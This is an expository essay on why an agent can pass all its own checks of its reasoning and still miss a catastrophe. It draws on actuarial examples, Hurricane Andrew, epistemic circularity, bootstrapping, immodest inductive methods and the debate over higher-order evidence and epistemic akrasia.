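# Limits of rational self-assessment: why an agent can meet its own standards and still miss a catastrophe

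## What it means for an agent to judge its own reasoning

Rational self-assessment is an agent's judgment of how reliable its own reasoning or conclusions are. The agent may be a person, a company, a scientific field or a computer program. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, asks how far such a judgment can be trusted, and statisticians, economists and psychologists have worked on versions of the same question. The difficulty is that an agent has to check its reasoning against its own standards, and something missing from those standards can still ruin the agent.

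A home insurer's actuaries might model ordinary yearly losses (fires, burst pipes, burglaries) well but omit one mechanism that has a 1 percent chance each year of bankrupting the firm and no effect in other years. The chance that this mechanism has no effect for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so after 50 years the insurer has probably passed every accuracy check its staff know how to run. Out of 100 such insurers, about 40 would have gone bankrupt by then. The other 60 would have clean records, and each would still face a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy from this mechanism the next year.

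The insurer's framework is everything the actuaries bring to the job: the hypotheses they consider, the way they weigh them, and the standards by which they judge their own reasoning. Nobody checks for the mechanism because it is not among the hypotheses.

The actuaries can check whether their probabilities are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another under the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three rules: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities under consideration sum to one, and the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. The best-known argument for obeying these rules is about betting. Suppose the actuaries give 75 percent to next year's claims staying below some figure and 30 percent to their not doing so. They should then be willing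 to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if claims stay below the figure and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if they don't. They would spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens. Coherence protects the firm from such guaranteed losses, but the rules apply only to the possibilities under consideration, so the actuaries can obey them and still omit the event that would ruin the firm.

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid (1982) points out that this alone does not make forecasts good. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The insurer has a different problem. Its model in effect gives the mechanism a probability of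 zero, which matches the record exactly because the mechanism has not acted in 50 quiet years.

Conditioning is the standard Bayesian rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. Suppose a more suspicious insurer starts out giving a 10 percent probability to the existence of a mechanism like this one. After 50 quiet years, conditioning lowers that figure only to about 6.3 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent would take roughly 239 quiet years. The first insurer, which started at zero, stays there because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out more generally that an agent who learns only by conditioning can never believe anything outside the range of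 possibilities it allowed at the start.

A model in this state is misspecified, meaning that the process that produces the data is not among the possibilities the model allows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) defines this formally for an agent with a family of models, which is correctly specified if it contains the true process and misspecified otherwise. An agent whose models are misspecified may or may not suspect it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes an agent who does not know which of its models is right, but accepts that the set will prove adequate in the long run, from one who will not commit even to that. The insurer does not doubt that its model is adequate, even though the model is misspecified.

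### Consistency and success

People call an agent rational for two different reasons, and the example shows the difference. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence (whether someone's judgments fit one another) from correspondence (whether they fit the facts). Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that later researchers have used both words so loosely that their meaning is unclear. He proposes instead to contrast rule-based rationality (following the right norms) with goal-based rationality (achieving one's goal).

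The insurer does well by the rule-based test. The goal-based test is harder to apply because one insurer's outcome is a poor measure of success. After 50 years, 60 of the 100 insurers have met their goal of staying solvent, but they reasoned in exactly the same way as the 40 that failed. A better measure is the share of insurers reasoning this way, in this world, that stay solvent, which is 60 percent over 50 years and about 37 percent over a century.

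Regulators have to write rules for this gap. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover "all quantifiable risks" at a 99.5 percent confidence level over one year. Its preamble describes this as ruin no more than once in 200 cases, calculated from the firm's "true risk profile". But an insurer's staff can only use the risk profile they know about. If the insurer in the example held exactly enough capital to bring its modelled chance of ruin to 0.5 percent a year, its real chance would be about 1.5 percent, three times the limit, even though its paperwork would be in order. Supervisors must check and approve a firm's internal model in advance, but to catch the error they would still have to think of the mechanism the firm missed.

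### Three ways to miss a catastrophe

Something close to the example happened to Florida's property insurers. According to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), many of them relied mainly on past losses, actuarial projections and underwriters' judgment until Hurricane Andrew came ashore on August 24, 1992. The storm cost insurers about $15.5 billion and made at least 11 of them insolvent.

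Past losses are a good guide to ordinary claims, which are frequent and mostly independent of one another. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001), actuaries usually price these claims from one to five years of recent data. Hurricanes, however, are rare and hit thousands of houses at once. The industry's claims record for homeowners' insurance went back only to 1960, too short a period for estimating hurricane losses, and the years after 1960 happened to have unusually few intense storms. The Academy adds that during a long quiet spell, an insurer that does not monitor its exposure can keep adding policies in the same vulnerable places, increasing its potential losses without any sign of this in its claims record.

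Part of the insurers' mistake was giving too little weight to a possibility they had considered. Everyone in Florida knew about hurricanes. Three months after the storm, Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the damage should have surprised no insurer, and was disturbed that, after 20 or so years with few hurricanes, so many people treated it as a freak event. Conditioning on new evidence can in principle correct this kind of mistake, because evidence can raise any probability that starts above zero.

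Another part was using a model that excluded the true process. A rate based on average past losses does not account for houses built on the coast since then. An actuary may know about the new houses and still use the formula. Weighing the past losses more carefully does not help, because no setting of the formula accounts for those houses.

The remaining way to miss a catastrophe is never to have thought of it. Roulette illustrates this. An American wheel has the numbers 1 to 36, a 0 and a 00, while a European wheel has no 00. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) compares a player who knows both wheels but wrongly believes this one is European, and so rules out 00, with a player who has never heard of the American wheel or imagined a 00. Suppose a third player thinks the wheel could be American but considers it very unlikely, so that the example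 covers all three errors. On a fair American wheel, there is an even chance that 26 spins pass without a 00, and during those spins none of the players sees any sign of a mistake. When 00 does come up, the player who thought it unlikely adjusts at once. The player who had ruled it out must retract a judgment, and the one who had never heard of it must learn that the pocket exists.

Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, also counts as surprises things that one party does not know but others do, alongside events judged too improbable to matter and events outside people's knowledge. Hurricane Andrew fits the first of these descriptions fairly well. Clark had founded a catastrophe-modelling firm in 1987 and had been arguing for the use of simulated storms instead of loss histories. According to Insurance Journal, the firm estimated within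 hours of landfall that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while the industry's early projections were in the middle single-digit billions.

A possibility that an agent has not thought of is usually called an unknown unknown, while a question the agent knows is open is a known unknown. Engineers had used both terms since the 1950s, but they became famous when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used them at a news briefing in February 2002. For the insurer, next year's total of fire claims is a known unknown, while the mechanism is an unknown unknown if nobody there has thought of it. Faulkner and colleagues make a finer distinction. Their naive roulette player knows that the next spin is an open question but has failed to imagine one of the answers, so in their terms the spin itself is still a known unknown. This distinction makes little difference to the risk of ruin, since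 an unimagined answer gets no probability in either case, so "unknown unknown" can cover both.

Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, notes that an auditor can sensibly claim that the insurer is unaware of a particular mechanism, but the insurer cannot claim this about itself, because naming the mechanism requires being aware of it. (Smithson's use of "unknown unknowns" is wider and also covers things people wrongly think they know.) The insurer can still suspect that its list of mechanisms is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models one agent without this kind of suspicion and one with it. The first always acts as if the truth lay among its current hypotheses, even after surprises have repeatedly forced it to abandon earlier sets. The second gives some weight to meeting evidence it will be unable to explain, and puts a rough value on that event, without being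 able to say what the evidence would be.

### The argument, and a stronger claim that does not follow

The insurer's predicament generalises into a short argument:

1. An agent draws the checks it can run on its reasoning from its own framework.
2. Some errors in a framework leave the results of those checks unchanged.
3. A catastrophe can come from such an error.
4. So an agent that passes all its own checks may still be heading for a catastrophe.

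Even if the insurer hired an outside modeller, as it probably should, its managers would use their existing standards to choose the modeller and decide whether to believe the answer. The option of hiring one therefore doesn't easily refute Premise 1. How strong an objection it is depends on whether an agent's standards can lead it to better ones, which the premise leaves open.

Premise 2 can be assessed using what Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call the severity of a test. Passing a test supports a model only to the extent that the model would probably have failed if it were wrong. Fifty years of forecasts are a severe test of the insurer's figures for fire and theft, but a weak test for the missing mechanism, because a firm exposed to the mechanism passes 60 percent of the time. The same record can be excellent evidence about one part of a framework and very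 weak evidence about another, and nothing in the record shows which parts it tests well.

Premise 3 distinguishes catastrophe from ordinary error. A mechanism with a 1 percent yearly chance of costing the firm a week's profit would go unnoticed for just as long, but once it acted, the actuaries would add it to the model and carry on. They would first observe a ruinous mechanism when it bankrupted the firm, too late to improve the model.

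The conclusion is modest. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and checking is still useful, since the suspicious insurer did learn something from its 50 quiet years. A critic could fairly call the conclusion obvious, because hardly anyone believes that passing one's own checks brings certainty. But people do disagree about how much it matters. If errors of this kind are rare, or if an agent can estimate how often its own checks miss them, each estimate needs little more than a caveat. If they are common and the agent cannot tell, its stated confidence about catastrophes may be worth very little.

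An agent can still sometimes detect faults in its own framework. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters by Gelman and others. Its first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect on the vote everywhere. When the researchers plotted the model against survey averages, the curves did not fit. They found this fault by comparing the model with the data, without testing it against a rival model. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Physicists in 1900 similarly had enough anomalies to know that Newtonian physics had problems before anyone had relativity to replace it.

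Faults are even easier to detect when the agent has a rival model for comparison. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the agent uses one model until the data favour a competitor by more than a set ratio, and then switches. Under this rule the agent abandons some wrong models but keeps others, so it makes sense to ask which faults an agent can find. The voting model's fault had left a pattern in data that the researchers already had and plotted, but the insurer's mechanism leaves no pattern until it takes effect.

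Philosophical arguments about whether a way of reasoning can be used to justify itself bear on premise 1. Theorems about probability and learning bear on premise 2. So do experiments on people, track records of expert estimates and tests of AI systems, because they measure how often self-assessment misses errors in practice. Inquiries into disasters supply the cases for premise 3.

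## Whether a way of reasoning can vouch for itself

The insurer's actuaries could respond to the argument by checking their standards as well as their forecasts. They would then need a way to tell good standards from bad ones, and they would have to check that too. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it goes back to the ancient Greek skeptics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* explains that ancient philosophers disputed whether there is a criterion for telling true impressions from false ones. The Stoics and Epicureans thought there was, and the skeptics asked how they could know they had found the right one. Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE, lists five lines of argument for suspending judgment, three of which rule out the obvious answers. Anyone who offers a proof of the criterion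 must then prove that proof, and so on forever. Anyone who assumes the criterion has given no reason to prefer it to a rival assumption. Anyone who defends it by pointing to the truths it has identified is arguing in a circle.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) compares sorting beliefs with sorting apples. People can pick out the bad apples because they already know how those look and taste. To pick out bad beliefs they need a method, but they would normally test the method by checking whether it separates good beliefs from bad, and to do that they must already be able to tell which are which. So it seems that people can't answer either "What do we know?" or "How do we decide whether we know?" without first answering the other.

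The skeptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. Chisholm describes two alternatives to skepticism. A "methodist" starts with a general test and accepts whatever passes it, as John Locke did in requiring beliefs to derive from sense experience. A "particularist" starts with particular things that people plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and works out general tests that fit them. Chisholm prefers particularism. He considers it arbitrary to adopt a sweeping test at the outset, and Locke's test, as David Hume applied it, ruled out knowledge of trees and houses as well as superstition.

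Chisholm admits that this begs the question against the other two positions, but he thinks they beg it too. His argument for it is little more than "the fact that we do know many things, after all". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the philosopher Robert Amico objected that this gives no independent reason to reject the rivals. Chisholm answered that particularism at least lets epistemology make progress, and that the problem has no solution.

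For the insurer, the particularist's approach is clearly better. Managers who trust the pricing formula will accept whatever it produces, while managers who start from losses they understand well, such as fires and burglaries, can find out that a formula gets those wrong. But a formula that omits the ruinous mechanism still fits all the cases they know. Chisholm quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on a traveller who takes a wrong road and suspects nothing while the road is good. Reid remarks that when the road ends in a coal pit, it takes no great judgment to see the mistake. The 40 insurers that went bankrupt also discovered their mistake only when the catastrophe happened.

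### Checking perception by perceiving

Alston (1986) describes the circle more exactly in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose someone wants to show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter. The natural evidence is its track record. But if one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and another looks and confirms it, the second person has used perception to check perception. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Inferring the goldfinch from an ecological theory, as astronomers inferred Neptune before anyone saw it, would still depend on perception, because the theory would rest on observations. The argument that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict and control events is circular too, since people have to look to see whether their predictions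 came true.

This differs from a crudely circular argument, whose conclusion is among its premises. Suppose the track record shows that 97 percent of a large sample of perceptual beliefs were true. The premises list the beliefs and the facts, and none of them mentions reliability. The argument is still circular because the person relied on perception to accept the premises. Alston calls it epistemic circularity when support for the reliability of a source of belief relies on that same source. He thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are in the same position as perception.

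Alston argues that a circular track-record argument can still justify the belief that perception is reliable, provided that seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there when nothing suggests a mistake. On that view, the observer can use such beliefs as premises for the induction without first having a justified belief about perception in general. Requiring that extra belief would start a regress, because the observer would need yet another belief to show that the enlarged set of conditions was adequate, and so on.

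The track record cannot persuade someone who really doubts perception, since that person has no reason to accept the premises. It also cannot provide what Alston calls full reflective assurance, in which the agent has defended every premise used at any stage. Someone who keeps asking for that assurance will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the crude sense too.

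So a person can be justified despite the circularity, but whether they are depends on facts that the circular argument cannot settle. This does little to reassure an agent that worries its framework is faulty. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a later paper on Alston's view, argues that letting circular arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than he thought. A well-known example involving a fuel gauge shows how serious these consequences can be.

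### The fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in 2000, and Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out in steps. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works and has no evidence either way. In fact it works well. Each day she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

The reading varies from day to day, but the third step is always the same. After many days, Roxanne has a long list of occasions on which the gauge was right and none on which it was wrong, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Epistemologists call this reasoning bootstrapping.

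Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, which justifies the first step. The gauge is reliable, which justifies the second, and the third follows from the other two. Reliabilism therefore seems to let her establish the gauge's reliability without testing it. The problem arises even without generalising from a list. If she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could conclude from a single day's reasoning that it was always right. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Titelbaum reports that Cohen concluded bootstrapping is possible in any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the agent has reason to think the source reliable. Alston's defence of the track record requires perception to justify beliefs in this way.

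Roxanne's check has no severity, in Gelman and Shalizi's sense, because she takes her belief about the tank from the gauge and so will record a match every day whether or not the gauge works. If the needle had stuck at "full" years ago, her list would show the same matches. A match has a probability of one on either hypothesis, so if she starts out giving the gauge a 50 percent chance of being reliable, conditioning on a thousand matches leaves her at 50 percent.

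Now suppose she checks the tank with a dipstick, which a working gauge would always match and a broken one would match by luck one time in four. Three matches in a row would raise her probability that the gauge works from 50 percent to about 98 percent, since a broken gauge would produce them only once in 64 tries. The matches are evidence only because the two readings could have differed.

Titelbaum calls procedures like Roxanne's no-lose investigations. Before such an investigation, the agent has no justification for some claim, but knows that the investigation will provide justification for the claim if it is true and will not count against the claim if it is false. In his illustration, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The King orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to make up convincing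 ones. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but they give the King no better reason to believe the rumour than he had before.

Vogel doubted this diagnosis. He pointed out that people know they are conscious by a process that could never return the answer "no", and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. Titelbaum replies that anyone in a position to know anything always has justification for believing that they are conscious. So nobody starts without justification for this belief, as Roxanne does for hers, and then gains it from a check that could not fail.

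The insurer's 50 quiet years are a weak test, but a better one than Roxanne's list, which even a broken gauge always passes. The insurer's actuaries could easily make Roxanne's mistake, though, if they filled gaps in the loss history with figures from their own model and then counted those figures among the model's successes.

A self-check can catch an erratic fault but miss a constant one. In a later discussion, Cohen considers someone who tests their colour vision just by looking at coloured things. If the colours seemed to keep changing, the person would have grounds for suspicion, so stable colours are some evidence that their vision is working. But if red things always looked green to them, the test wouldn't reveal it.

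Philosophers disagree about how a theory of justification should deal with Roxanne. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to skepticism. If she needs a reason to trust the gauge before she can learn from it, people would seem to need a reason to trust their senses before they can learn anything at all. Crispin Wright answers, in Titelbaum's account, that people are entitled to trust perception without evidence, but not a fuel gauge. Others deny that a person with justified premises is always justified in believing what follows from them. Fumerton (2025), in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, holds that on any satisfying answer, justifying the belief that one's belief is justified must add nothing to the assurance one already had. The dispute is about what counts as justification. Even a philosopher who accepts bootstrapping to avoid skepticism has to grant that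 Roxanne's list doesn't test the gauge, since a broken gauge would have produced the same list.

### Methods that recommend themselves

*Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis, 1971) showed why an agent would be mistaken to ignore its own self-approval, even though self-approval is easy to get. David Lewis considers someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic rule for setting degrees of belief from evidence. The person wants the most accurate method but needs some method to estimate accuracy. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where the reader has to know which one to read in order to find out which one to read.

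Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If a method is not immodest, then by its own estimate some rival is more accurate. Anyone who trusts the method accepts that estimate, so if they want accuracy, they should switch to the rival. Trust in such a method is therefore unstable, and immodesty is a minimum requirement for any method worth trusting.

Vouching for itself is only a minimum requirement for a way of reasoning, and even crystal-gazing can meet it. Lewis borrows the case of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

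How much the requirement narrows the choice depends on how many other methods meet it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, which differ only in a number λ (lambda) that measures caution. If a sample of *s* things contains *sᵢ* things of kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds in all, the probability that the next thing is of kind *i* is

(*sᵢ* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

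In effect, the method adds λ imaginary observations, divided evenly among the kinds, to the real ones. Suppose an insurer's actuaries sort years into quiet and ruinous, and have seen 50 quiet years and no ruinous ones. With λ = 2, they give the next year a 1 in 52 chance of being ruinous, or about 1.9 percent. With λ = 0, they give it no chance. With λ infinite, the record makes no difference and the chance stays at 50 percent.

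Using a measure of accuracy from Carnap, Lewis proved that for any given sample, exactly one of these methods is immodest. When everything in the sample is of one kind, as in the insurer's record, that method is λ = 0. Lewis thought this plainly unacceptable, because someone who uses λ = 0 and has seen only one thing must be certain that the next will be of the same kind. He still required a method to be immodest, and looked for the fault in his other assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy.

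Lewis's estimates were indeed at fault, because they included how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out. Once those circumstances are excluded, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty rules none of them out.

A short calculation shows why. Let the penalty for a forecast be the squared gap between the stated probability of ruin and the outcome, which is 1 for ruin and 0 for a quiet year. An actuary who gives ruin a probability *p* expects a forecast of *q* to incur a penalty of

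*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. So the actuaries at 0, 1.9 and 50 percent all expect their own forecast to do best, although the true figure is 1 percent. (Dawid proved a related result, that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.) The actuary at 50 percent expects a penalty of 0.25, the one at 1.9 percent expects about 0.019, and the one at 0 percent, who has ruled out ruin, expects none. If we chose the method whose users expect it to perform best, we would choose the one that rules out ruin.

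### Why Gödel's theorem is a different matter

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, sounds like a proof of all this. It applies to formal systems that include a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, then no one can prove its consistency from those axioms.

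The proof uses a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, because a contradiction would follow from such a proof. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within the system, so the system contains a proof that if it is consistent, then G holds. If it also contained a proof of its own consistency, the two would together give a proof of G, which a consistent system cannot contain.

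The theorem concerns consistency and does not rule out an agent vouching for its own reasoning. The nearest counterpart to consistency in the insurer's case is coherence, which its actuaries can confirm by checking that a finite table of probabilities adds up. Their probabilities were coherent all along. The theorem also limits only what can be proved from a fixed set of axioms. Gerhard Gentzen proved ordinary arithmetic consistent in 1936 using a principle that does not follow from its usual axioms, and mathematicians are confident that it is consistent partly because nobody has ever found a contradiction in it. An agent assessing its forecasts cannot expect a proof and already relies on similar evidence.

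The obstacles are also opposites. A consistent system of Gödel's kind cannot prove its own consistency, whereas any empirical method, good or bad, can easily be supported by its own standards. The two cases are alike in that passing one's own test is not evidence of reliability. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can also "prove" its own consistency, and finding such a proof would give no reason to trust the system.

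### Repairs at sea

None of this shows that circular support is a sign of unreliability. Roxanne's gauge works, and an insurer that faces no hidden mechanism can have the same clean record as one that does. A skeptic would need further evidence to move from "perception can't be checked without perceiving" to "perception is probably unreliable."

A stronger reply is that people have more than one source of belief. Touch can correct sight, for example, when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. The goldfinch check is also circular, but it could have failed, since the second observer might have looked and found no bird. Roxanne's third step had no way to fail, which is a more damaging defect than circularity.

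How independent a check is depends on the fault in question. The dipstick is independent of the gauge, but Roxanne reads both with the same eyes, so it would not reveal a fault in her eyesight. Similarly, an outside modeller who works from the same claims history as the insurer would not be independent of faults in that history. Clark's simulated storms were closer to an independent check, because they did not depend on past claims. Even with an independent check, agents have to decide what to do when its result conflicts with their own conclusion. This is a question about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether their own reasoning was sound.

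The most ambitious reply comes from the Vienna Circle philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can never put it in dry dock, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others. Alston comes close to this view, suggesting that a person may be able to isolate and defend any single assumption, though nobody can do so for all of them at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar answer to the problem of the criterion, in which people start from the beliefs they have and keep dropping, adding and reweighting them until the whole gives the best explanation they can find. On this view, neither particular judgments nor methods have to come first.

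Neurath's picture of how people improve their standards seems right, and it limits what premise 1 of the argument can mean. An agent's checks come from its own framework, but the framework can change, and the new one may include checks the old one lacked. Gelman and his colleagues made such a change when their plots of American voters did not fit their model and they rebuilt it.

But sailors usually mend the planks that leak, and people likewise tend to fix a model once its errors show. The voting model's errors showed, whereas the insurer's model will probably show none for 50 years, and its actuaries could bring all their beliefs into good order without adding the mechanism. They might still find it by luck, by curiosity or by listening to somebody like Clark, but nothing in Neurath's picture guarantees that they will find it in time.

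The philosophical argument therefore supports a limited form of premise 1. Whenever an agent checks one part of its framework, it relies on other parts it is not checking at that moment, and its approval of its own reasoning is evidence only to the extent that a faulty framework would have led it to disapprove. Philosophers cannot work out how often a faulty framework would do so from the idea of self-assessment alone. The insurer's case has a definite answer only because the example stipulates the mechanism and its yearly probability. For real agents, the answer depends on which faults they have and what traces those faults leave.

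## What to do with evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of evidence that one's own reasoning may be faulty. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and maps and correctly calculates that she does. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this sort of calculation at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

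The gauge readings are first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether Aisha has enough fuel to arrive. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which matters here only because it gives her reason to doubt her own thinking. A colleague on the ground who worked from the same readings could stay confident that she will arrive, but both of them would worry if the tank were leaking.

Philosophers disagree about what Aisha should now believe. She could give up her conclusion, dismiss the doubt, or keep the conclusion while accepting that she is probably not justified in believing it. Philosophers call the third option epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against one's better judgment.

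### Giving up the conclusion

In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen imagines solving a simple logic puzzle, feeling sure of the answer, and then learning that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, and they notice nothing. Christensen thinks he should lose confidence in his answer even if he is one of the 20 percent who are immune. He asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer, and whether, if the answer were a critically ill patient's dose, it would be acceptable to prescribe it without having someone check it.

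The drug does not change the fact that the puzzle's premises entail the answer, so Christensen has to set aside conclusive reasons in order to lower his confidence. He accepts this odd result because the alternative looks worse. If Aisha could keep using her fuel calculation, she could argue that the readings show she has enough fuel, that this is what she concluded, and that the altitude therefore hasn't affected her. If 100 pilots do the calculation at that height, about 50 get it wrong, but all 100 can use this argument to conclude that the altitude hasn't affected them.

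Christensen's Independence principle blocks the argument, because it bars an agent from relying on a piece of reasoning when judging whether a warning about that reasoning is right. Aisha therefore has to set her calculation aside and judge her reliability by the altitude, which leaves her 50 percent confident that she has enough fuel.

Under the squared penalty used earlier to compare the actuaries' forecasts, 100 pilots who stay 99 percent confident in their answers receive an average penalty of about 0.49. If they all drop to 50 percent, the average is 0.25. The 50 pilots who calculated correctly would score better by staying confident, but none of the pilots can tell who is in that group, so lowering their confidence is the better policy.

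The principle is hard to state exactly. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, concedes that existing versions are vague or ambiguous. For instance, Aisha shouldn't ignore everything about her calculation, because if hypoxia mainly impaired her long division, it would matter whether she had done any. Thomas Kelly objects that the principle makes rationality too easy to achieve. A pilot who botched the calculation seems to erase her mistake by lowering her confidence to 50 percent. Christensen replies that a pilot who got every step right has still been more rational than one who didn't, even if they end up equally confident.

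### Giving up the doubt

Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that no situation can require a belief and also permit the agent to think that belief irrational. His premise is that epistemic akrasia, holding a belief while thinking it irrational, is always a rational flaw. If an agent thinks a required belief irrational, then holding the belief is akratic and lacking it violates the requirement, so the agent is irrational either way.

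From this, Titelbaum argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. He means mistakes about the rules, not about facts such as one's altitude. The thesis is surprising because a rational person can be wrong about almost anything else if the evidence is misleading enough. Claire Field's reply, *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), starts from that platitude and argues against Titelbaum's thesis.

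In *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, Skipper derives a similar result from the popular principles that people's beliefs should fit their evidence and that their beliefs should match what they think they ought to believe. Together, these principles imply that evidence can never support certain false beliefs about what it supports. Anyone who can't accept this has to give up one of the principles.

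Titelbaum's argument does not by itself settle which belief Aisha should drop. Christensen could accept it and reply that, once she knows her altitude, her total evidence no longer requires her to think she has enough fuel. Titelbaum, by contrast, holds that when two people assess the same evidence differently, whoever assessed it correctly should stick to their conclusion. By the same reasoning, Aisha should trust her calculation and dismiss the doubt.

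Titelbaum's thesis implies different advice for the 50 pilots who were right and the 50 who were wrong, and the pilots can't tell which advice applies to them. Titelbaum can answer that he is evaluating states of mind, not giving instructions. That seems a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't help a pilot decide whether to head out over the Pacific.

### Keeping both

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and other "level-splitters" think Aisha can rationally believe both that there is enough fuel and that her reasoning was probably faulty. The readings support the first belief, and the altitude supports the second.

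According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that a regress follows if the rule "believe what your evidence supports" has an exception for warnings that one's reasoning is faulty. A warning could also cast doubt on the revised rule, which would then need another exception, and so on. Stopping the regress requires some rule that is immune to doubt, but if any rule can be immune, it is unclear why the original one can't be.

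Christensen faces a similar difficulty. He holds that people should doubt a view when able thinkers reject it, but some able philosophers reject this principle, so people who accept it should doubt it too. Adam Elga replies that such principles must be exempt from the doubt they require, drawing on Lewis's argument that an agent's basic methods must support their own use. Christensen thinks people should keep following the principle while doubting it, and he accepts that this makes them akratic.

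An example from Timothy Williamson makes akrasia look less strange. An unmarked clock has a single hand that jumps from minute to minute. Chloe sees the hand pointing to about 20 minutes past the hour, and in fact it is at 20. She should be most confident in 20 but give some probability to 19 and 21. Her confidence in 20 is exactly right if the hand is at 20, but too high if it is at 19 or 21. So Chloe can work out that her confidence may well be too high and can't be too low, even though it is the confidence she ought to have.

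Christensen's *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) compares two general models of higher-order evidence and finds that the more promising one makes akrasia more common than people suppose. His *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that akrasia is sometimes rational. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021), call the case for banning it surprisingly weak, but Grajner and Schmidt defend a ban in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*.

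Examples like Chloe's don't obviously justify Aisha in keeping her conclusion. Sophie Horowitz objects that if Aisha may keep it on one flight, she may do the same on many, and could then use bootstrapping to give herself a perfect record, as Roxanne did for her fuel gauge. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't recommend keeping the conclusion either. She thinks the belief may stay justified, but that a pilot who holds on to it shows a disposition to ignore credible warnings, and that people with this disposition do worse than people who heed them. She and Christensen therefore largely agree about what Aisha should do.

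### Correcting confidence by one's record

How far should an agent lower its confidence? Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), considers an eyewitness who is 95 percent sure that John committed a murder and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose the research shows that witnesses who are 95 percent sure are right only 70 percent of the time. Roush's rule is to adopt the 70 percent. If *q* is the claim that John did it, P is the witness's confidence and PR is objective probability, the rule is

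P_new(*q*) = P_old(*q*, given that P_old(*q*) = *n* and PR(*q*, given P_old(*q*) = *n*) = *z*) = *z*.

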